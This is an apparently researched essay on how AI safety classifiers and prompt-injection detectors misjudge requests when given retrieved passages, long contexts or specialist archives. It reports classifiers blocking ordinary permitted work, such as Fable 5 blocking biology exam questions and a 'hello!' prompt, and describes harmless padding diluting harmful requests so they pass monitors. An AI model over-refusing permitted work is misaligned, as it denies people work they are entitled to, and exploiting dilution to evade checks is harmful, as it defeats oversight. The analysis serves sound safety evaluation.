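*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, published in October 2025, tested three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two open models from OpenAI, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which the researchers turned into classifiers by giving them Llama Guard's instructions. They took 6,795 harmful queries from seven public test sets. Each classifier judged every query twice, once alone and once joined to its five best-matching passages, all from English Wikipedia. Since the passages were harmless, a robust classifier should give the same verdict both times. The flip rate measures how often it doesn't:

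flip rate = cases where the two verdicts differ / all cases

When the classifiers checked queries, the flip rate (the share of verdicts that changed) averaged 10.9% and ranged from 3% to 24%. Llama Guard 4 had the highest rate, and about 90% of its changes replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. Llama Guard 3 had the lowest rate in its family, and both GPT-oss models had even lower rates. Across the five classifiers, 72% of changes were from correct to wrong. Because every query was harmful, each of these changes meant that a classifier missed a harmful query. The share of queries missed rose by 7.3 percentage points.

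The researchers also tested how the classifiers judge replies. Eight language models answered the queries with the passages in their context, which produced 54,179 responses. Each classifier judged each response twice, once with the query alone and once with the passages added, and 8.4% of verdicts changed. GPT-oss-20B had the second-lowest rate of changed verdicts on queries but the highest on replies, at about 15%, while Llama Guard 4 became the steadiest of the Llama Guard models. Developers therefore can't assume that a classifier that handles added documents well on one task will do so on the other.

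The responses had no safety labels, so the researchers read a sample of the changed verdicts. For each classifier, they took 30 from replies to harmful queries and 10 from replies to safe ones. The table shows the share of those changes that made the verdict worse.

| Classifier | Replies to harmful queries | Replies to safe queries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 57% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 33% | 80% |
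| Llama Guard 4 | 80% | 70% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 73% | 40% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 77% | 30% |

The right-hand column is very rough, since 30% is three cases out of ten. However, on replies to harmful queries, the documents corrected twice as many of Llama Guard 3's verdicts as they made wrong. Across the whole sample of replies, 46.5% of the changes went from "safe" to "unsafe", so the documents changed verdicts in both directions almost equally often.

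A single document was enough to cause most of the changes. As the number of documents increased from one to ten, GPT-oss-20B's flip rate on replies rose from 12.4% to a peak of 15.5%, and the other classifiers' rates rose by about one percentage point. For some classifiers, adding documents also made the changes more likely to be mistakes. New mistakes rose from 55% of Llama Guard 4's changed verdicts on queries with one document to 95% with ten.

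The relevance of the passages made only a small difference. Replacing the matching passages with random ones lowered flip rates on replies by 1.4 to 2.6 points for four of the five classifiers. On queries, random passages lowered flip rates for three classifiers and raised them for the other two.

The researchers tried two remedies, and neither helped much. Letting GPT-oss-120B reason for longer cut its flip rate by about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 on replies. The smaller GPT-oss model often reached its output limit while reasoning, and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases. The researchers also instructed the classifiers to ignore retrieved passages. This lowered the flip rate of three classifiers on queries and of all five on replies, but for four of the five it raised the share of query flips that were mistakes.

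That result suggests that telling the classifier to treat notes as data may not work. Claude Code's permission classifier avoids the problem because it never receives the contents of files.

### When a changed verdict is a false positive

A changed verdict can mean four different things, and only one of them is a new false positive.

| Request | Verdict alone | Verdict with documents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
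| Harmless | Passed | Flagged | New false positive |
| Harmless | Flagged | Passed | False positive corrected |
| Harmful | Flagged | Passed | New miss |
| Harmful | Passed | Flagged | Miss corrected |

The main test used only harmful queries, so its 10.9% includes no false positives. To measure those, the researchers ran 1,569 safe queries from two test sets designed to expose overcautious systems. The documents changed about 14% of the verdicts on these queries, but only a third of the changes were for the worse, and the false positive rate fell. If the averages are taken at face value, the documents corrected about nine false positives and caused about five for every 100 safe queries.

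The researchers call this a "benign-context bias" because ordinary encyclopedia text pushes verdicts towards "safe", whether or not the query is safe. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found a similar effect in agents that act through a physical or simulated body. Giving one guardrail the agent's camera image as well as its plan cut false positives from 26.8% to 18.1%. The paper attributes the drop to a diluted danger signal, which also lets attacks through.

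Those tests paired alarming queries with bland documents, whereas the historian has a bland query and alarming documents. If documents shift a verdict towards their own character, Wikipedia articles will make "safe" more likely and notes on a weapons plant will make "unsafe" more likely. The closest evidence is from Nawal and colleagues, whose neutral requests to summarise a page sometimes triggered Llama Guard, but only when it also received the page. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) also suggests that the character of the added text matters, not just its length. Placing a harmless document around a planted instruction lowered a detector's score, while meaningless padding of the same length raised it.

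A simple model shows why this pull could be unfair without making the check any more accurate. Suppose an archive adds a fixed amount a to the score of every request:

score with archive = score of request alone + a

The amount an archive adds to a request's score, a, is negative for a bland archive and positive for the historian's. If a were the same for everyone, the developer could move the threshold by a and restore the old verdicts. In practice, a would vary between archives while the threshold stayed fixed. The historian would get more false alarms, and someone who surrounded a harmful request with recipes would get past the check more easily. To improve accuracy, an archive would have to raise the scores of harmful requests more than those of harmless ones.

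### Long texts and missed harm

The historian's 20 notes come to about 16,000 tokens, much longer than the texts on which developers train and test most open classifiers. To measure the effect of length, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, hid short samples of harmful and harmless text inside Wikipedia passages, producing texts of 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 15 open classifiers on these texts, counting strict and lenient settings of the same model separately.

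The classifiers caught an average of 76% of harmful samples in the shortest texts and 25% in the longest. Average accuracy on harmless samples fell by only 1.3 points. Llama Guard 3 became more lenient, with the share of harmless samples it passed rising from 92% to 98% and the share of harmful ones it caught falling from 66% to 15%. A few models declined much less, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which caught 84% of harmful samples in the shortest texts and 69% in the longest.

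Chen and colleagues then separated the effect of length from that of dilution, the shrinking share of the text that the harmful sample takes up. They filled the whole text with copies of the harmful sample, so it grew longer without becoming diluted. Detection fell only from 85% to 68%, which suggests that dilution caused most of the earlier drop.

Measurements inside six of the classifiers support this. A language model gives each part of its input a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to one. The harmful sample's share of attention fell by a factor of three to five between the shortest and longest texts. When the researchers hid everything except the sample, detection rose from 48% to 70%.

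Their most effective remedy is to split the text into chunks of 64 to 512 words, judge each chunk separately, and flag the whole text if any chunk looks harmful. They do this only for texts that the classifier has already passed as a whole. When they adjusted the chunk size to the length of the text, the method improved detection on both attacks and the artificial texts. But the historian might do worse under this system. The classifier would judge each passage about the production plant without the chapter headings and deadlines that explain it, and one flag would be enough to block the request.

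The nearly flat false positive rate also gives the historian little reassurance. Chen and colleagues needed filler that was clearly harmless, so they screened their Wikipedia text with several classifiers and discarded every chunk that any of them flagged. This removed the kind of text that fills the historian's archive.

Transcripts of coding agents are even longer, often exceeding 500,000 tokens, according to Martin and Roger's *Classifier Context Rot*. They found that frontier models used as classifiers miss dangerous actions more often as the transcript grows. *Paranoid Monitors* reports a different failure in artificially lengthened records of an agent making bank transfers. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless records higher suspicion scores on average than malicious ones, so raising the threshold is little help.

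Both of these results may be right, because monitors differ a great deal. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results did not predict the drop. A developer therefore has to test a classifier on contexts as long as those its agents produce.

### Harmless tool results and trigger words

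The clearest evidence of false alarms on retrieved material comes from detectors of indirect prompt injection, which should in principle let the historian's notes through. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 of these detectors on material an agent ordinarily reads. The test replayed the correct tool calls for tasks in two existing benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without running a language model or adding any attack, so everything the tools returned was harmless.

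Individual detectors flagged anywhere from none to over 90% of harmless results. ProtectAI's second detector flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of AgentDojo's tool results and 67% of τ-bench's. Since most tasks need several results, these flags would have stopped 69% of tasks in AgentDojo and 80% in τ-bench. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to the two-word message "Password updated."

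The best detector, from Horizon-Labs, flagged none of AgentDojo's harmless results and 0.7% of τ-bench's. At thresholds that allowed 1% false positives, it caught 82% of the injected instructions in AgentDojo and 100% in τ-bench. Its developers had trained it on attacks planted in documents and tool results, which suggests that such training can make a large difference.

Liu also found that a classifier can miss an attack in a tool result even when its training data contained the attack's wording. PIGuard was trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions in the τ-bench test, but only as short prompts. When the instructions appeared inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52% of the attacks that used those 53 and 56% of the attacks that used new ones. A developer who trains a classifier on short prompts can't assume that it will work on files.

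Other detectors react to individual words. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes a model trained to resist injection that refused harmless software documentation about how to "ignore whitespace differences" because it contained the word "ignore". In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words common in attacks. They ran several detectors on the prompts with and without those words.

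| Detector | Flagged with trigger words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues also report a larger contrast. ProtectAI's detector flagged 13.8% of ordinary safe prompts and 53.9% of safe prompts with trigger words. But these are different sets of prompts, so the removal test is better evidence of the trigger words' effect. It shows that trigger words explain many of the false positives from ProtectAI but very few from Deepset, which flagged nearly everything.

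Changing the threshold for flagging a prompt doesn't necessarily help. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that scored above 0.98 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. It also flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts about security, instructions and related subjects, which they had selected from public collections. The detector made many of its mistakes with high confidence. In one training run, it gave about a third of the harmless prompts in a larger test set a score of at least 0.9. No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging fewer than 10% of the 872 prompts.

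Shire and Kim chose those prompts to be difficult, so 31% isn't an estimate for ordinary users. But a specialist's archive may resemble the difficult set more than ordinary traffic. Unfamiliar subjects can lead a classifier to flag harmless text even when they are unrelated to security. A simple classifier based on word frequencies flagged 25% of harmless texts from the European Court of Human Rights and none of the medical texts.

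This suggests how a weapons classifier could go wrong, although injection detectors have a different task. If the harmful examples in its training data often name pathogens and the harmless ones rarely do, the classifier can do well in training by looking for the names, and it then judges intent by subject.

To reduce false positives, Shire and Kim trained on harmless examples that contain the alarming words. This almost eliminated false positives on test prompts they had written themselves, but left many on prompts from the public collections. A classifier trained on invented historians' notes may likewise handle invented notes well and real ones badly.

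Not all safety classifiers are sensitive to trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), two general safety classifiers, ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard, had no false positives on harmless prompts with up to three trigger words. The rate for Granite, another general classifier, rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three. However, a classifier can also avoid false positives by flagging very little, and one version of ShieldGemma caught only 41% of harmful samples even in Chen and colleagues' shortest texts.

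### Quoted text mistaken for a request

A classifier can also go wrong by treating a document as the user's own words. The standard instructions in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* tell the classifier to assess the last user message, which the template fills with both the Wikipedia passages and the query. Read literally, this means judging the passages as if the user had written them. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore come from the format, although rewriting the instructions to explain the format helped only a little.

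Liu's results directly support telling classifiers where each text came from. One detector, Sheltron, accepts a source label with each text. When Liu labeled tool results as tool results instead of "other", false positives fell from 29% to 11% on AgentDojo and from 86% to 4% on τ-bench.

But the label didn't reliably help Sheltron separate attacks from harmless text. At thresholds that allowed 1% false positives, detection rose slightly on τ-bench, from 92% to 95%, and fell on AgentDojo, from 30% to 20%. Some of the improvement on AgentDojo must therefore have come from lower scores for both attacks and harmless text.

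Giving Sheltron the user's request along with the tool result raised its false positive rate from 11% to 26% on AgentDojo and from 4% to 70% on τ-bench. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so its developers may never have trained it to use the request. The request would help a person judge a tool result, but a classifier has to learn how to use it.

The position of text in a prompt can also cause errors. Li and colleagues gave models two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A version of Llama 3 trained to resist prompt injection refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, probably because attacks in its training data usually came near the end. The study tested a model's own resistance to injection rather than a separate classifier, but a classifier trained on similar examples could learn the same shortcut.

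### Why exchange classifiers did better

Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier refused fewer production queries than separate checks on prompts and replies, and attackers seem to have found fewer ways past it. This is consistent with the results on retrieved documents because the added context differed. A prompt and its reply help explain each other. If a user invents code names for chemicals, the prompt shows what those names mean in the reply. A retrieved passage, however, may have been included only because it matched a few words of the request.

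Cunningham and colleagues also trained their classifiers differently, using artificial examples based on written rules about weapons, whereas most of the open classifiers cover many kinds of harm. Anthropic's classifiers may therefore handle archives better than Llama Guard does, but their low refusal rate doesn't show this.

The studies also measured different things. Cunningham and colleagues' refusal rate is an average over all production traffic, so it could stay low even if a classifier blocked a large share of weapons historians' requests. The flip rate comes from test queries chosen to be harmful or look harmful, so a rate of 10.9% doesn't mean that one in nine ordinary requests would get a different verdict.

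Added context can help when it is relevant to the decision. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026), a judge that received an agent's proposed action but not the state of the system it would affect had a false positive rate of 25%. Deleting a folder, for example, may be routine or disastrous depending on its contents and whether there is a copy. The historian's publishing contract could help as much, if the classifier gave it enough weight against 20 notes about a weapons plant.

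### An experiment with three archives

To test whether more context makes the verdict more accurate, researchers could recruit people with real specialist archives, such as weapons historians, vaccine scientists and security analysts. Each participant would write harmless requests like those they make at work. The researchers would run every request through the classifier with no archive, with an unrelated archive and with the participant's own archive.

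The unrelated archive, perhaps a cookery writer's notes, should supply passages of the same total length as those from the participant's specialist archive. If both archives change the verdicts in the same way, the cause is probably length or dilution, but if only the specialist archive changes them, the cause is more likely its subject. The researchers should save the retrieved passages and give every classifier the same ones, much as Liu replayed fixed tool calls.

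The test also needs harmful requests, because otherwise a classifier that passed everything would score best. Experts could write these and run them with the same archives, since a dangerous user might own the same papers as a historian. Some requests should depend on a file, like "finish the protocol in my file", because scoring the whole context is most likely to help with those. Each of these should be compared with the same sentence paired with a harmless file. Specialists who didn't know the classifier's verdicts would decide which requests were harmful.

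The researchers should report both error rates at the threshold the provider uses. They should then adjust the threshold in each condition until the false positive rates match, and compare the misses. This comparison would show whether the archive helps the classifier separate harmful from harmless requests or merely moves all the scores up or down. Another run with every passage labeled by source would show whether the labels improve the separation.

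The experiment would have to be large. If a classifier flags none of n independent harmless requests, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is roughly

3 / n

Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 harmless requests, none of them flagged. The requests would have to come from many people, because 3,000 requests about one historian's archive would mostly retest the same notes.

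Outside researchers could run the half of the test that uses harmless requests on a commercial product by counting how many are blocked. The provider would have to run the rest, because only it can read the scores and choose what the classifier receives. If including participants' own archives reduced misses at the same false positive rate, that would be good evidence for whole-context scoring. If the archives only added false alarms, the provider would do better to keep them out of the score.

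## How false alarms add up across a large archive

In most experiments on added documents, researchers gave a classifier one request and compared two verdicts. An assistant working from a large archive may read hundreds of passages in a week, and a classifier may score some of them many times. Even a very low error rate per passage can therefore interrupt the archive's owner often.

### From one passage to a whole archive

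Suppose a classifier scores every passage separately and blocks the request if any of them goes over the threshold. Let p be the chance that it wrongly flags one harmless passage, so the passage gets through with probability 1 − p. If an error on one passage makes an error on the next neither more nor less likely, two passages both get through with probability (1 − p)^2, and n passages with probability (1 − p)^n. The rest of the time, at least one false alarm stops the request:

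chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table shows this calculation for three illustrative error rates. The lowest, 0.05%, is the share of live queries that Cunningham and colleagues flagged with their weapons classifier. They did not measure it on passages from an archive.

| Error rate per passage | 20 passages | 200 passages | 1,000 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
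| 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% | 99% |
| 5% | 64% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When the chance of a false alarm on a request is small, it is close to n × p, the number of passages times the error rate per passage, so doubling the passages roughly doubles the risk. To block no more than 0.05% of harmless requests that draw on 200 passages, a developer needs an error rate of about one in 400,000 per passage. Confirming that rate would take a test on about 1.2 million harmless passages with no flags.

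*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) applied this any-passage rule to 683 commercial contracts, using eleven detectors of planted instructions. The researchers had added no attacks to the contracts, which averaged about 15 passages of up to 512 tokens each. Four detectors flagged more than 60% of the contracts, and one of those flagged 92%. Only one detector flagged none, and it was no better than chance at recognising planted instructions.

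### Why specialists get most of the errors

The error rate p varies a great deal between users. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. One classifier, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt telling it what to detect, flagged 0.3% of ordinary harmless prompts, 14% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks, and 20% of harmless conversations about security. Some of the security questions asked how a past breach had happened, as a historian of computer crime would. If those rates applied to passages, a set of 20 ordinary passages would cause at least one false alarm 6% of the time, and a set of 20 passages like the security questions would do so 95% of the time.

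When Kramár and colleagues set thresholds for their probes, they deliberately counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless security question. This is sensible for a product whose users rarely discuss hacking, but people who discuss it all day get more of the false alarms. *TRACE* (2026), which studied safety checks on agent runs, found that most false positives occurred because the checks mistook security-related words such as "disarm" for violations.

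An average error rate doesn't show how false alarms are spread among users. Suppose 10,000 users each have 200 harmless passages, and a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of these 2 million passages, or 1,000. If the errors fall at random, about 950 users get at least one. If they all fall on 100 specialists, each specialist gets about ten. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second the product may be close to useless for the specialists.

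Errors also cluster within an archive, so the formula's assumption of independence fails. If the classifier wrongly flags one of the historian's notes on a production plant, it will probably flag others that use the same vocabulary. For a given average p, the chance of at least one false alarm ranges from p, if the classifier flags either all the passages or none, to n × p, if it never flags more than one. For 200 passages at 0.05%, the range is 0.05% to 10%. Clustering therefore makes an archive less likely to cause any false alarms, but an archive that causes one will probably cause many more.

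Heimann and colleagues found that scores clustered strongly by contract. For some detectors, differences between contracts accounted for up to 97% of the variation in scores. The number of passages sometimes mattered less than the kind of text. One detector from the company ProtectAI flagged 43% of the contracts in a public collection and 61% of those in the commercial set, although the public contracts averaged 21 passages and the formula would therefore predict more false alarms among them.

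### What a flag means when misuse is rare

A classifier can have a low false positive rate and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags, because harmless users vastly outnumber malicious ones. Let b be the share of sessions that are malicious, d the share of those that the classifier detects, and f the share of harmless sessions that it flags. Then

share of flags that are correct = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

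Suppose one session in 100,000 is malicious, and the classifier flags 95% of malicious sessions (d) and 0.05% of harmless ones (f). In 100,000 sessions, it will probably catch the malicious one and will also flag about 50 harmless ones, so about one flag in 54 is correct. If every session instead draws on 200 passages, each with a 0.05% chance of a false alarm, f rises to 9.5%. The classifier then flags about 9,500 harmless sessions, and only about one flag in 10,000 is correct. Raising d barely changes this, because it can't go above 100%.

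Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described the same problem in computer security. His example was a small network that produces a million log records a day, with two break-ins that each affect ten records. If a detector caught every break-in and wrongly flagged about one record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Citing research on power station and factory operators, Axelsson expected most of them to stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time.

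The harm from false alarms depends on what the provider does after a flag. If a flag only switches one request to a weaker model, a developer might accept 10,000 false alarms to stop one attempt to build a biological weapon. That response is automatic, so repeated false alarms don't make it less reliable. If a person reviews each flag, however, reviewers would spend almost all their time on innocent people's work and might become careless about the rare real threat.

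Monitors for agents already produce many false alarms. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that between 39% and 58% of alarms came from safe runs, depending on the monitor and test set. Unsafe runs are much rarer in ordinary use than in such test sets, so an even larger share of alarms would probably be false there. The false and genuine alarms had similar scores, so changing the threshold would not have separated them reliably.

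### Why published rates are hard to compare

Anthropic gave a flag rate of under 5% of sessions for Fable 5's safeguards, while Cunningham and colleagues reported 0.05% of queries, so comparing the two requires knowing how many queries a session contains. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, a session of 100 queries would have a 4.9% chance of at least one flag. In sessions of ten queries, a 5% session rate would mean that about 0.5% of queries were flagged. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the average session length.

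Both figures are rates per query, not per passage, so a query that retrieves 20 notes counts the same as one that retrieves none. To estimate the historian's risk, one would need the rate for queries that retrieve a similar number of notes on similar subjects.

Long agent runs cause the same difficulty. *DreamGuard* (2026), which presents a safety check for agents, counts a safe run as a false positive if any step triggers an intervention. A rate measured this way will tend to rise with the number of steps, even if the check is equally accurate at each one. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting results for both individual steps and whole runs.

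Even a false-alarm rate per passage depends on how the software divides the text. Heimann and colleagues split 683 contracts into passages of up to 512 tokens, and got 10,054 passages with one model's tokenizer and 12,185 with another's.

The average rate across all users can also be low when the rate in one profession is very high. If 2% of sessions were about biology and every one of them fell back to another model, the overall rate could still be well under 5%. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent test from June 2026, found that errors at launch varied widely by subject. It used 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable's safeguards blocked all 15 questions in high school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of the 15 in virology, but none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics.

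The test's overall rate was 36%, but a different mix of subjects could have produced almost any figure. The results are also out of date, because Anthropic's August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% and was aimed partly at educational questions like these. The update did much less for professional research, so a virologist may notice little difference even if the average improves a great deal.

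An improvement in accuracy can also make less difference in a large archive. Suppose an update cuts the error rate on the historian's notes by 85%, from 5% to 0.75%. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would fall from 64% to 14% for 20 notes, but only from almost 100% to 78% for 200.

### How a classifier's design changes the sum

A classifier can score the whole context as one text instead of judging each passage separately. This removes the multiplication by n but makes the result depend on how the classifier combines evidence from different parts. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds using short prompts, then tested several methods on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them filled with computer code.

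| How the probe combined its scores | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole text | 0.5% | 99% |
| Highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens | 1.2% | 3% |
| Highest single-token scores, added across 20 sets of weights | 82% | 0% |

Averaging token scores across a long text avoids false alarms here mainly by missing attacks, because the text dilutes a short harmful request. Taking the highest score instead causes more false alarms as texts get longer, since they contain more tokens that might score too high by chance. First averaging within small groups of tokens worked much better than either method. But the harmless prompts contained ordinary code, whereas an archive full of security reports might have many high-scoring groups.

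Another option is to require several flags before acting. Apple (2021) planned this for a photo-scanning system it later dropped. In *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*, the company assumed its software might wrongly match one photograph in a million. At that rate, if a single match were enough to flag an account, a library of a million photographs would have a 63% chance of a false alarm. Apple instead set the threshold at 30 matches, which it expected to keep the risk of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

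That calculation also depends on how the errors are distributed. In *Revisiting First Impressions*, Lewis (2021) objected that Apple's software might not treat all kinds of images alike, and that Apple had revealed little about the photographs in its tests. The same objection applies to a specialist's archive. If a classifier wrongly flags one in five of the historian's notes on weapons plants, 200 of them will produce about 40 flags and pass a threshold of 30. Requiring a minimum number of flags also suits a search for collections of illegal images better than a search for weapons instructions, since a single document could contain complete instructions.

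A second classifier can remove many false alarms before they affect anyone. The final false positive rate is then

final rate = share of harmless cases escalated × share of those that the second stage also flags

In Cunningham and colleagues' trial, only about one in 110 escalations led to a flag. But a long archive would give the first-stage probe many chances to escalate, so how often a specialist's harmless files are flagged depends largely on the second-stage classifier. Developers have to test that classifier on harmless texts that the probe wrongly escalates, because if both stages react to the names of pathogens, the second will flag many of the same texts.

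Heimann and colleagues reduced false alarms with a two-stage classifier. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly flagged 1.7% of the commercial contracts. Sending its flags to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 reduced this to zero without missing any more planted instructions, and cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus for everything. With only 683 contracts tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.4%.

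A provider could also save the verdict on each file and reuse it until the file or the classifier changes. The software would recognise an unchanged file by its hash, a short code calculated from the contents. Each of the historian's 3,000 notes would then have one chance to cause a false alarm, instead of a new one each time the agent retrieved it. Apple's plan had the same advantage because it would have checked each photograph once, at upload.

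If the classifier wrongly flagged a note, the saved verdict would stop the agent every time it opened that note, until somebody corrected the verdict. The correction would also be saved, so the historian would have to complain only once. But a saved verdict can cover only the file, so the classifier would still have to check each new reply.

### Long runs, memory and other people's text

If a classifier's verdicts aren't saved, it may check the same passage many times as an agent works. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026), the probe on Claude Opus 5 runs on every request, and an agent makes a new request at each step. If 20 notes stay in the context for 90 steps, that makes 1,800 note checks. With a 0.05% chance of a false alarm per check, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 59% if every check were independent, but only 1% if each note always got the same verdict.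 The real figure is probably between the two.

Whether later steps can change a note's score depends on the classifier. A probe like the one Cunningham and colleagues built scores each token using only the text up to that point, so later steps don't change its score for an earlier note unless the software summarises the history or moves the note. If a classifier rereads the whole context and gives a single verdict, its verdict may change at any step because the text around the note has changed. With either kind, one false alarm can interrupt the work. According to the independent Fable test, an error in one subagent can also halt the main agent's session.

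Anthropic warns that a blocked request can cause more blocks while it stays in the conversation. Starting a new conversation removes the request but leaves the assistant's memory in place. If the assistant has stored that the historian studies weapons plants, the classifier may receive that fact even when the historian asks for a recipe. A note that short is unlikely to cause a block by itself, but it could push borderline scores over the threshold in many separate conversations.

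The text that causes a false alarm may also come from someone with no connection to the user. A news report about an outbreak or a stranger's email could contain enough alarming language to stop an agent that opened it. This could happen by accident, though someone might do it deliberately to disrupt other people's agents. Heimann and colleagues' test included a harmless contract clause that asked any AI reviewer to state the agreement's effective date. Haiku flagged the clause as manipulation in about 80% of the contracts where the researchers inserted it, while the two-stage check flagged it in none.

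## What happened to people working with their own research material

The fullest public record of such errors in a working product comes from Anthropic's Fable models, whose classifiers score the whole context. Since the first Fable model came out on 9 June 2026, Anthropic has changed the safeguards several times, and users have published many examples of mistaken blocks. It is usually clear that a block happened, but much harder to tell whether the typed request or something the software added caused it.

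### A launch with most biology blocked

At launch, Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead and promised to tell users each time.

Anthropic's descriptions of how much biology this affected are not quite consistent. In the launch announcement, it wrote that "most requests" on biology and chemistry would fall back. Its *fable 5 fallback billing guide* extended this to every topic related to biology and cybersecurity. In August, Anthropic wrote that it had intentionally launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked".

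The company also reported that "more than 95%" of Fable sessions had no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. Since most people seldom ask about biology, both claims could be true even if Fable was nearly useless to biologists at launch.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards also affected independent tests. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, but still scored 53%, the highest result recorded up to then. Across several benchmarks, Fable ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but much lower when testers counted refusals as failures. How much a researcher loses when a weaker model takes over also depends on whether its answer is good enough for the job.

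### Blocked at "hello!"

Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, quotes a bug report from the launch by Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation. According to the report, Fable switched to Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on the first turn of "essentially every session" on Famulare's account. In one session, the report says, Famulare had typed only "hello!" and the context contained no repository content, tool calls or file reads.

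The greeting can't have been the whole cause, because 77 of 120 questions got past Fable's safeguards on the first turn in the independent exam test from the same month, which also ran through Claude Code. Something particular to Famulare's account or computer probably explains the different result, but nobody has published the text that the classifier scored.

According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, the first request of a Claude Code session includes the user's message, the contents of CLAUDE.md (a file of standing instructions) and the git status (a list of recent changes to the project). Anthropic warns that if a repository contains security or biology material, this added context alone can trip the classifier. mcp.directory's *Fable 5 in Claude Code* repeated the warning soon after the launch.

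Famulare had ruled out repository content as the cause, but Claude Code also sends directory names, and a disease modeller may well name folders after diseases. The cause could also have been a personal instruction file kept outside the repository, or the descriptions of any connected tools. These are all guesses. Starting a session in an empty folder with a neutral name and the customisations switched off would have helped to tell them apart.

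The other complaints Claburn collected are harder to interpret. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, posted that Fable flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. At launch, the classifier was broad enough that the word alone might have triggered it, but a note about immunology in Claude's memory could also have raised the score. The quoted post doesn't show which happened.

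In another bug report, a user complained that Fable refused to help edit a résumé for an "Application Security Architect". The résumé could plausibly have caused the refusal, since it has to list security skills, but the request to edit it might have been enough because the job title contains the word "security". A third user asked Anthropic to allow work on laboratory management systems that had nothing to do with research.

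These cases show that the classifiers blocked harmless work, and Famulare's case strongly suggests that text the user hadn't typed was involved in the block. The cases can't show how often this happened, because people whose sessions went smoothly had no reason to file a report.

### The test with 120 exam questions

The exam test included a control model, which the bug reports lacked. It used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard question set for testing AI models. Three subjects were unrelated to the safeguards, three were ordinary coursework close to biology or chemistry, and two were subjects the classifiers seemed likely to target.

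Each question went into a separate run of Claude Code, with an instruction to reply only with the letter of the answer. A script recorded either an answer or a usage-policy error, so nobody had to judge whether a reply counted as a refusal. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* gives the results for Fable 5 and for Opus 4.8, which received the same questions through the same software.

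| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 | Blocked on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| High school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Opus answered every question, so the blocks must have come from Fable's safeguards and not from the test software. Workspace text is also unlikely to have caused them, because three subjects had no blocks and Claude Code would have sent much the same workspace text with the mathematics questions as with the biology ones. The questions themselves were therefore almost certainly the trigger in this test. The test is good evidence that the launch classifier reacted to subject matter, but it provides no direct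 evidence about files, memory or search results.

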